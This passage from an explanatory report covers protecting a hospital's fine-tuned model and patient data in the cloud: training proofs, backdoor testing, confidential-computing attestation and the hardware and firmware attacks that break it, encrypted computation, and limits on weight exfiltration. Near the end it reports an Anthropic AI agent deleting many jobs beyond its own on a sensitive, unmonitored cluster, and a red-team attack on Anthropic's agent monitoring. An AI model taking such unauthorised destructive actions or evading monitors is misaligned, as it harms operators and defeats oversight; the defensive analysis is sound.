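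*zkDL* (2023) proved complete training steps for a small network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, took far longer on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the work by proving only the updates to an adapter, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) takes a similar approach.

| System | What it proves | Model tested | Time to produce the proof |
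|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Each training step | 10 million weights | Under a second per step |
| Kaizen | Each training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each adapter update | Adapter of rank 16 | 31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Proving 10,000 adapter updates at 31 seconds each would take about 87 hours, although the customer could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* handles the largest model in the table because it proves the model's test score rather than its training, despite thexname. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the provider proves the model's score on them. This prevents the provider from swapping models or training on the questions, but the test would still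 miss a rare trigger.

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. If the agreed dataset is already poisoned, a model trained on it will still pass. Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on random features would also pass unless the proof covered the random numbers, so the customer should supply those numbers.

### What a customer can do today

The hospital should keep a private test set that the training job can't read. Testing the returned model on it would reveal poor accuracy, a substituted model or a clumsy backdoor that damages one kind of answer, as the bomb trigger did in *BadNets*. Adding likely triggers to the test notes, such as future dates and the name of every drug the hospital prescribes, would catch some backdoors that ordinary notes miss. It would not catch backdoors that rely on an arbitrary phrase or a signature check.

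The hospital should record hashes of the base weights, code, container image and settings, including the random seed, as well as the notes and labels. The hashes would reveal any later change to these files, but they would not reveal poisoning that happened before the hospital recorded them or prove that the provider used those files.

Repeating the training elsewhere is the strongest of these checks, and a job of about an hour, like Dana-Farber's, is short enough for the hospital to repeat in full. With the same type of GPU, the same software and settings that make the calculation repeat exactly, a second provider should produce an identical adapter. A mismatch would reveal altered code, swapped data or edited weights, even if no detector could find the backdoor. If a run is too long to repeat, the hospital could check random steps, though it would be less likely to catch a brief change.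 If the hardware differs, it can only compare the two models' answers, which would miss a rare trigger. Even a full repeat would miss poisoned notes, labels or original Llama weights, because both providers would start from the same files.

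## Keeping data and models encrypted while the cloud uses them

Clouds normally encrypt files in storage and messages on the network, but ordinary software can't train or run a model on encrypted data. The hospital's training job therefore has to decrypt the patient notes, and the notes and the adapter stay readable in memory until the job ends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who might read them there: the software that manages virtual machines, the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, or someone with physical access to the server.

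Confidential computing decrypts data only inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation let a provider compute on data it never decrypts, but they are thousands of times slower.

### How a confidential job runs

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the graphics processor. The hospital's job would run in six steps:

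1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host software never has. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded at the start and signs a report containing it. The GPU signs a report of its own. These signed statements are the attestation.
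3. The hospital checks both reports against the manufacturers' certificates and its own list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the hospital's key service sends the key that decrypts the notes, locked so that only this virtual machine can open it.
5. The job decrypts the notes inside the protected memory and trains the adapter.
6. The job encrypts the adapter before saving it, or encrypts an answer before sending it to a clinician.

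In simplified form, the processor's report is

report = Sign(*k*_chip; *m*, *v*, *n*, *p*)

where *k*_chip is a secret key in the processor, *m* is the fingerprint of the software and *v* is the version of the processor's firmware. The random number *n* comes from the hospital and stops anyone from reusing an old report. The public key *p* belongs to the new virtual machine, and the hospital uses it to lock the decryption key. The hospital should release that key only if the signature is valid, *n* is the number it just sent, *m* is on its list and *v* is recent enough.

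The hospital can find out which *m* to expect by building the software image itself and calculating its fingerprint in advance. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, cites an open-source tool for this. The key service should also run somewhere the cloud provider doesn't control. If the provider checks the reports and holds the key, the hospital is trusting the provider again.

This arrangement would limit several of the attacks on storage and shared servers. An intruder with a stolen storage key would get only encrypted notes. One who added code to the approved image would change *m*, and so would not receive the decryption key. An intruder who escaped from a neighbour's container and took over the host could not read the protected memory, provided the hardware worked as intended.

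### What attestation covers in current services

Google Cloud rents confidential virtual machines with one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor that supports TDX. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used one to test language models for Anonym, part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Attestation on such a machine covers the software it started with and the state of the GPU. Customers choose the software, so they also have to decide which fingerprints to accept. Wang and colleagues were measuring speed and did not claim that their setup was secure. They ran their tests with Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned software at startup, turned off. A real customer would need to check that setting as well as the confidential mode.

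Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices, does more of this work for the user. According to Zhou and colleagues, it combines hardware attestation with published software images and servers that keep no data after answering. Outsiders can inspect the published images, so someone other than Apple may have examined the software that the fingerprint identifies. But the service is built for Apple's own features, so a hospital can't simply move its training job there.

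Phala Network's dstack lets developers put ordinary containers into TDX virtual machines with few changes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found a gap in how dstack combined attestations. With a stolen Intel attestation key, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. The report proved that a genuine GPU was running in confidential mode somewhere, but not that it was processing the customer's data. Two applications, a notebook host and a language-model interface, passed the check while running with no hardware protection.

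#### Approved software can still be vulnerable

A matching fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the hospital approves a serving program that opens pickle files, a malicious model can run code inside the protected virtual machine and read everything there. If the approved program writes prompts to a public bucket, attestation will still succeed even though the prompts are exposed. These protections also don't reveal a backdoor in the model or a false label in the training data.

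The fingerprint may also leave out something that affects how the software runs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) discusses earlier research on the tables that a host gives a virtual machine to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the startup fingerprint did not include. A hostile host could use them to put its own code into the virtual machine's operating system without changing *m*.

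Confidential mode doesn't automatically stop leaks between tenants through a shared prompt cache. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested whether a hardware-protected server keeps customers' prompts separate when those customers share a cache.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They measured how much the protection slows jobs on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs by running each job with and without it on the same machine. The GPU's own calculations barely slowed. The delay came from encrypting data passing between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

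Each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Output fell by a third. Software that records the commands once and replays them as a group avoids most of this delay. Another popular program lost 34% to 39% because confidential mode made the GPU wait while each new token was copied out. A software change removed nearly all of that loss.

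| Work | Hardware | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, improved software | One B200 | Output about 1% lower, 6.5% in the worst test |
| Answering, standard software | One B200 | Output 34% to 39% lower |
| Answering, improved software | Eight B200s | Output about 3% lower with long answers, 14% with short ones |
| Answering | One H100 in Google Cloud | Output 15% to 17% lower |
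| Training | Eight B200s | Steps 11% to 13% longer, 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| Training | Four GPUs, in a January 2025 study | Steps 8.7 times as long on average |

The first row is closest to the hospital's case because the test ran a compressed model with 72 billion weights on a single GPU. The worst result came from prompts of 4,096 tokens with answers of 1,024 tokens.

The H100 figures are from Wang and colleagues, who report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by the ordinary speed instead, which gives drops of 15.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests, so a hospital that planned its capacity using figures from a quiet day could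 run short on a busy one. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. They did not trace the cause of the delay, and better software might reduce it.

Encryption slows training more when the work is spread across several GPUs, because they constantly exchange corrections to the weights and must encrypt every exchange. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured a 41.6-fold slowdown for GPT-2-XL, an older language model, on four GPUs. Sending the corrections in fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown to about threefold. The B200 results are far better, but the two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hardware alone has improved.

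Neither study establishes how much confidential mode slows training across many servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that, on their equipment, this mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the main processor on both sides, but they did not measure the delay. A company training a large model from scratch has to account for this problem, though a hospital fine-tuning an adapter on one GPU can ignore it.

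### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that broke the protection using interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's memory and its motherboard. One team's Battering RAM and the other's WireTap worked on DDR4, an older kind of memory. The WireTap team then extended its method to DDR5, which newer servers use, in an attack called TEE.fail. WireTap and part of TEE.fail targeted SGX, an Intel feature that protects a section of one program instead of a whole virtual machine.

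| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 |
| WireTap | A key for forging Intel SGX attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | A key for forging Intel SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks need brief physical access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says WireTap takes under 45 minutes. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes an account of TEE.fail that says it takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already does. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, warns that maintenance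 staff or a government could install the board and leave no trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

The weakness lies in how server processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the memory holds

*c* = E(*k*; address, data)

so the same data at the same address always produces the same *c*. Someone watching the memory doesn't know *k*, but can see when a value repeats. A program that signs a message looks up entries in a table according to the digits of its secret key. The TEE.fail researchers matched the encrypted lookups to the encrypted table entries and worked out Intel's key from a single signature.

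Varying the encryption randomly with each write would hide repeated data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older protection for personal computers did this and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so the problem will last as long as those servers stay in use.

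#### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. It gave the Battering RAM team the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. When researchers with physical access found a way to run code on AMD's security processor, the company also called that outside its threat model, but *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025.

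The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings and vet its staff, and who mainly fears intruders on the network. Someone who steals a password remotely can't install a circuit board in a locked data centre. For a hospital using a large cloud, remote intruders are probably most of the risk.

That offers little reassurance to customers who bought confidential computing so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. They include anyone using a marketplace that sends work to unfamiliar companies, or a network that accepts any machine with a valid attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation report to join a test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received a secret from which the network derives its keys. They recommended that networks stop admitting unknown operators on attestation alone.

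Forged reports can also hurt a customer whose own provider is honest. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for any software. If the hospital's check accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker who diverts the hospital's connection to that server will pass the check and receive the hospital's decryption key.

The hospital can prevent this by accepting only processors that the cloud provider lists as its own, since the stolen key belongs to a different machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre a confidential virtual machine is running in. Both measures depend on the data centre's physical security.

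### Attacks that need only software

Confidential computing is meant to resist a hostile host, so manufacturers can't dismiss an attack as out of scope if the host's own software can carry it out. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that changed how an AMD server routed data internally during startup. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious host could then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD released firmware updates for three generations of its server processors, and customers have to ask their provider whether it has installed them.

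The vulnerability behind Shen and Qin's May 2026 attack is harder to fix. It affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware, which the server's remote-management system often allows. An intruder who reached a GPU cloud's management network might be able to do both.

AMD had tried to make old firmware harmless. Each processor has a secret seed *s*, and firmware of version *v* receives, in simplified form,

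*k*_v = H(H(…H(*s*)…)), with H applied 255 − *v* times

Because nobody can run the hash H backwards, someone who breaks version 3 can calculate the keys for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. The customer can therefore trust a report signed with a newer version's key. But anyone who obtains *s* can calculate every key. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then extracted *s* because the processor didn't prevent changes to the circuits holding it. They could then forge a report for any version.

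AMD said it saw no need to act on the extraction, since the attack depends on the earlier flaw. That answer is weak because customers were supposed to guard against the earlier flaw by checking the attestation for old firmware, and the extraction makes that check useless on Milan. The faulty startup code is built into the chip, so an update can't replace it. A hospital that wants protection from the host should refuse attestations from Milan processors, which it can recognise by the product generation in their certificates.

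### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption does not depend on protected hardware. The hospital encrypts a note and keeps the key, and the provider computes on the encrypted form. If E(*a*) is the encryption of a number *a*, the provider can calculate

E(*a*) ⊕ E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*) and E(*a*) ⊗ E(*b*) = E(*a* × *b*)

without learning *a* or *b*. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the rest. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before the provider has to refresh it, in an expensive operation called bootstrapping.

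In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a piece of the data. For example, the hospital could split a number *x* into *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃, choosing the first two at random, and send one piece to each of three companies. No single piece reveals *x*. The companies can add numbers by adding their own pieces, but multiplying requires them to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. If enough of the companies pool their pieces, they can recover *x*.

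*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU to generate text from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights under homomorphic encryption. For the earlier step of processing the prompt, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, using the same model and a private prompt of 128 tokens. Dana-Farber's notes averaged 14 times that length. For multi-party computation, Zhou and colleagues cite PUMA, which took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

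Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, point out that existing homomorphic systems need the customer's computer to take part after every token. Their system selects each token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready. They tested it on GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million weights. Storing earlier results cut the bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072, but a token still took 544 seconds on an H100, after more than an hour to process the prompt.

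| Method | Model | Time per token | Time to write a 200-token summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | 7 billion weights | 0.04 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Homomorphic encryption, customer online | 8 billion weights | Just under 100 seconds | About 5.5 hours |
| Multi-party computation | 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes | About 17 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, customer offline | 124 million weights | 544 seconds | About 30 hours |

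These times exclude prompt processing. The confidential-GPU figure comes from Wang and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B while the machine was also answering other requests. The tests ran on different hardware, but those differences are far too small to explain gaps this large.

Besides being slow, these systems protect less than their strong mathematics may suggest. Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the procedure correctly, even if it tries to learn from the data it handles, so their guarantee doesn't cover a server that deliberately returns a wrong summary. Their server also holds the model in readable form, so an intruder there could copy the hospital's adapter, though not read its notes.

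### Protections that customers can use alone

Zhou and colleagues' November 2026 review covers 120 studies, of which 52 are on attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 are on defences. Ten of the defences use cryptography or hardware to guard against the provider. These are eight systems for computing on encrypted data, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and a method of proving that a model computed its answer correctly. Customers can't adopt any of these ten without the provider's cooperation. Researchers had tried only two of the eight encrypted-computing systems on models with at least 7 billion weights.

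That result is partly unavoidable, because the provider has to run whatever protocol protects the computation. How much the provider must cooperate varies a great deal. A hospital can rent a confidential virtual machine from a cloud that offers one, much as it would rent any other machine, but a customer of an ordinary inference API can't get similar protection unless the company behind the API rebuilds its service.

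Zhou and colleagues found six defences against the provider that such customers could use on their own. Five of them alter or hold back sensitive parts of the prompt before sending it, sometimes using a small model on the customer's own computer. These five hide names better than meaning, so a note without the patient's name can still describe a rare illness in a small town. Removing more detail makes the answer less useful.

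The sixth, model equality testing, checks whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers statistically. In mid-2024 its developers tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models at nine companies, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's original weights. The test can reveal a swapped or heavily compressed model, but it doesn't keep the prompts secret.

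## Making large-scale copying slow and visible

An intruder who gets past every protection described so far still has to move the stolen files to another computer. How long that takes depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The table compares a fast data-centre connection with one that the owner has deliberately slowed to 1 megabit a second.

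| What the intruder copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 13 days |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 3.2 days |
| The hospital's adapter | 168 MB | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 487 patient notes | 3.5 MB | 0.003 seconds | 28 seconds |
| An access key | Under 1 KB | Under a microsecond | Under 0.01 seconds |

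Slowing the transfer to thirteen days helps only if staff notice it before it finishes. If they take a day to spot it and cut the connection, the intruder gets 10.8 GB, which is about 8% of the private model but 64 times the size of the adapter. Limits on outgoing transfer speed therefore protect large models far better than adapters, keys or text.

### How tight a limit can be

In a report on protecting model weights, based on interviews with about 30 experts, the American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends limiting outgoing data. It suggests, for example, a server that lets approved researchers run any code on the weights but sends out no more than 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying the 140 GB model would take 40 years and copying the adapter 17.5 days, but copying the patient notes would take less than nine hours.

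A cap on the total amount of data leaving a data centre limits theft however the intruder gets in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that nobody can steal more than 10 GB of anything from a data centre that lets out only 10 GB. But the cap has to cover every way out. Someone with a stolen key can copy weights straight from a storage bucket, bypassing the serving machine's connection, so the owner also has to restrict where storage requests may come from.

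To leave a wide margin, RAND suggests treating a model as at most a tenth of its stored size, because a thief may take only 4 bits of each weight, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. The 140 GB model then counts as 14 GB, which would take 31 hours to copy out at 1 megabit a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) gives another reason for a margin, since better compression shortens the transfer.

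The experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some told RAND that the limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to users. Practicality depends partly on how much text a service sends. For its second-highest level of security, RAND suggests capping a site's yearly output at about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. At 25 tokens a second per user, the site could answer about 16 people at a time, far too few for a popular chatbot.

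A hospital could work under a much lower cap, since a thousand 200-token summaries come to about 0.8 MB a day. With a cap of 5 MB a day, an attacker would need more than a month to copy out the adapter, but could still copy out the training notes in one day.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing a model's answers to make limits on outbound data less restrictive, because text generally compresses better than weights. In its strictest design, the most capable model answers questions using only a few bits, and a weaker model outside the protected area writes the full text.

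An intruder might also disguise weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for this. It also recommends that an inference server send a message only in reply to a request, so that a compromised server can't start a transfer by itself. An accomplice could still send the requests, so the paper combines this rule with identity checks on users.

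### Fewer copies and fewer people

Limits on copying from one data centre don't protect the weights if another copy is on a laptop. RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places and preventing researchers from making their own copies. This prevents forgotten, unguarded copies, but researchers have to wait for time on an approved machine when they want to try something, and the company has fewer backups unless it plans them.

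Even on approved machines, most people need to use the weights without downloading them. An interface for clinicians can accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests an interface that returns the model's final outputs and another that passes corrections back through it. The security team has to examine such interfaces carefully, because anyone who can repeatedly call a function that reads one weight at a time can eventually copy the whole model. These restrictions also limit engineers, since much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights.

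An incident at Anthropic shows the benefit of keeping attackers from copying a model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of Anthropic's report, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model if they had copied the weights.

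Copying the full weights is sometimes necessary, for example to open a new data centre. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy, and at least two people to approve changes to security-critical code. One stolen login or one dishonest employee would then not be enough to make a copy or change that code. Two people working together can still defeat the rule, and so can one engineer if the system has a "force" button that skips it. The rule also delays urgent work, such as a repair at night when the second approver is asleep.

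RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to model weights. RAND's benchmark allows 100 people to run code under an output limit, 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network and 20 to make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

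Without logs, the owner of stolen models or data may never learn what happened, though logging doesn't stop the theft itself. Anthropic ran into this problem when one of its own AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started the work, and Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that would confirm this. Someone has to read the logs, and RAND recommends storing them where programs can add entries but not edit them, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

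Decoys are cheaper. A company can put a fake copy of its weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to open, with an alarm that goes off when someone does. The hospital could put the same alarm on an invented patient file, like those it might leave with suppliers. It would have to keep the file out of the training folder, or every training run would set off the alarm and the model would learn from invented data. RAND includes decoys but notes that many experts think they don't work. A careful intruder may recognise a decoy or never come across it.

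### RAND's five levels

RAND groups its measures into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who accessed the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
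| 3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised users |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Outgoing limits built into the hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not serving customers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and much less about the last two. At the extremes, some believed that level 3 would keep out anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the attackers in level 5. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. A later RAND report extends the levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

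The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies do not publicly state their levels and that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A company that kept weights there would fail even level 2, however good the rest of its security was.

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers would have to start building now to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in an enclave inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Data exceeding that limit would travel between buildings on encrypted disks.

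That would make it difficult or impossible to train one model across several sites, as companies do today. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying training updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their companies do not necessarily endorse all of it.

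### What developers say and what outsiders can check

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run on staff computers, and "preliminary" limits on data leaving the places where weights are stored. Anthropic did not publish the size of those limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying its models would take.

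Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and restrictions on where storage may be located. Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of the ten, and according to ai.rud.is, readers can't tell which six. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic writes that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can currently withstand either group.

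Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is using more data centres, run by providers whose security varies. As it blocks other ways of copying its models, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Since February 2026, it has made some of those protections, including one of RAND's levels, conditional on competitors adopting them too, arguing that it would otherwise fall behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, identifies the level that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry as level 4. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted that isolated networks, which level 5 requires, would be feasible within one to two years. It set a deadline of July 2027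 for most of a long list of smaller improvements.

OpenAI has explained its approach in more general terms. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an older OpenAI statement that outsiders use its most capable models only through an API, to keep the weights under control. The statement names Microsoft as a partner, so the protection depends on more than one company.

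Outsiders have checked very little of this. Early in the year, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted Anthropic report, but it was about whether Claude might commit sabotage. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That was a real test, but of monitoring rather than weight storage. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, written after the August report, notes that the trust had not requested one.

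The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short even of its own standard, which is supposed to protect against corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Part of the dispute is about staff at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but don't have permission to access the weights. Nobody has published the details of those partners' security that would be needed to settle it.

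### What the EU code asks

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Developers can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act or show compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

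According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers who sign up to the chapter agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout a model's life. Each developer specifies a "Security Goal" and chooses measures to meet it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights, preventing unauthorised network access and guarding against insiders. Because the measures depend on the goal, two developers could both follow the code but be prepared for quite different attackers.

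The chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", not to the systems other companies build with them. The AI Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. One pass over Dana-Farber's 487 notes with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷, using the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token. That is roughly a 27-millionth of the threshold, so the hospital is far outside the chapter's scope. A GPU cloud that only rents out machines is also outside it, as is a company like Fireworks that runs and fine-tunes other firms' models, unless it also develops a model of this kind. A developer that signs the code may pass some requirements on to its cloud provider by contract. The provider's other customers get no commitments under the code and have to rely on their own contracts and other laws, such as those on personal data.

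### A large cloud or one's own machines

RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms, because building their own security is more likely to introduce flaws than remove them. Its Level 2 requirements include security updates on production systems within 21 days and a qualified team on call day and night. Level 3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more. Few hospitals could spare that many people for one language model. Large clouds also pay outsiders to find flaws, with top rewards in six figures at Microsoft and Google, according to Nanos and colleagues.

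The argument for owning the machines is that a cloud adds other tenants, the provider's staff, default accounts with excessive permissions, and storage that anyone with a stolen key can open from anywhere. RAND partly agrees when the attackers are stronger. It rules out sharing machines with other organisations at level 3, and it suspects that no standard cloud service is good enough for level 4.

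Cloud companies also vary widely in quality. Cyprus Mail's *AI growth exposes weaknesses in neocloud infrastructure* (2026) reports on an audit of 50 GPU clouds that found significant gaps in networking and security expertise. Of these companies, 43% were looking for engineers and specialists to fill urgent shortages. SemiAnalysis's tests are consistent with this, so advice to trust a large cloud doesn't apply to a company chosen only because its GPUs are the cheapest.

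Owning the machines doesn't guarantee security either. Companies themselves ran some of the Ray clusters that attackers captured, and a private server with overdue updates and an open port is easy to find. A hospital would need to know how often similar organisations suffer breaches in the cloud and on their own machines, but none of this evidence makes that comparison.

For a hospital without its own security staff, a dedicated machine in a large cloud, with narrow permissions, is probably the safer choice. A hospital that already runs a well-maintained data centre could instead train on a server with no internet connection, because its compressed model needs only one GPU. Staff could carry the finished adapter out on an encrypted disk after two people had approved it. A remote intruder would then have no connection through which to copy even 3.5 MB of notes from that server, although the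 hospital's records system would still hold the originals.
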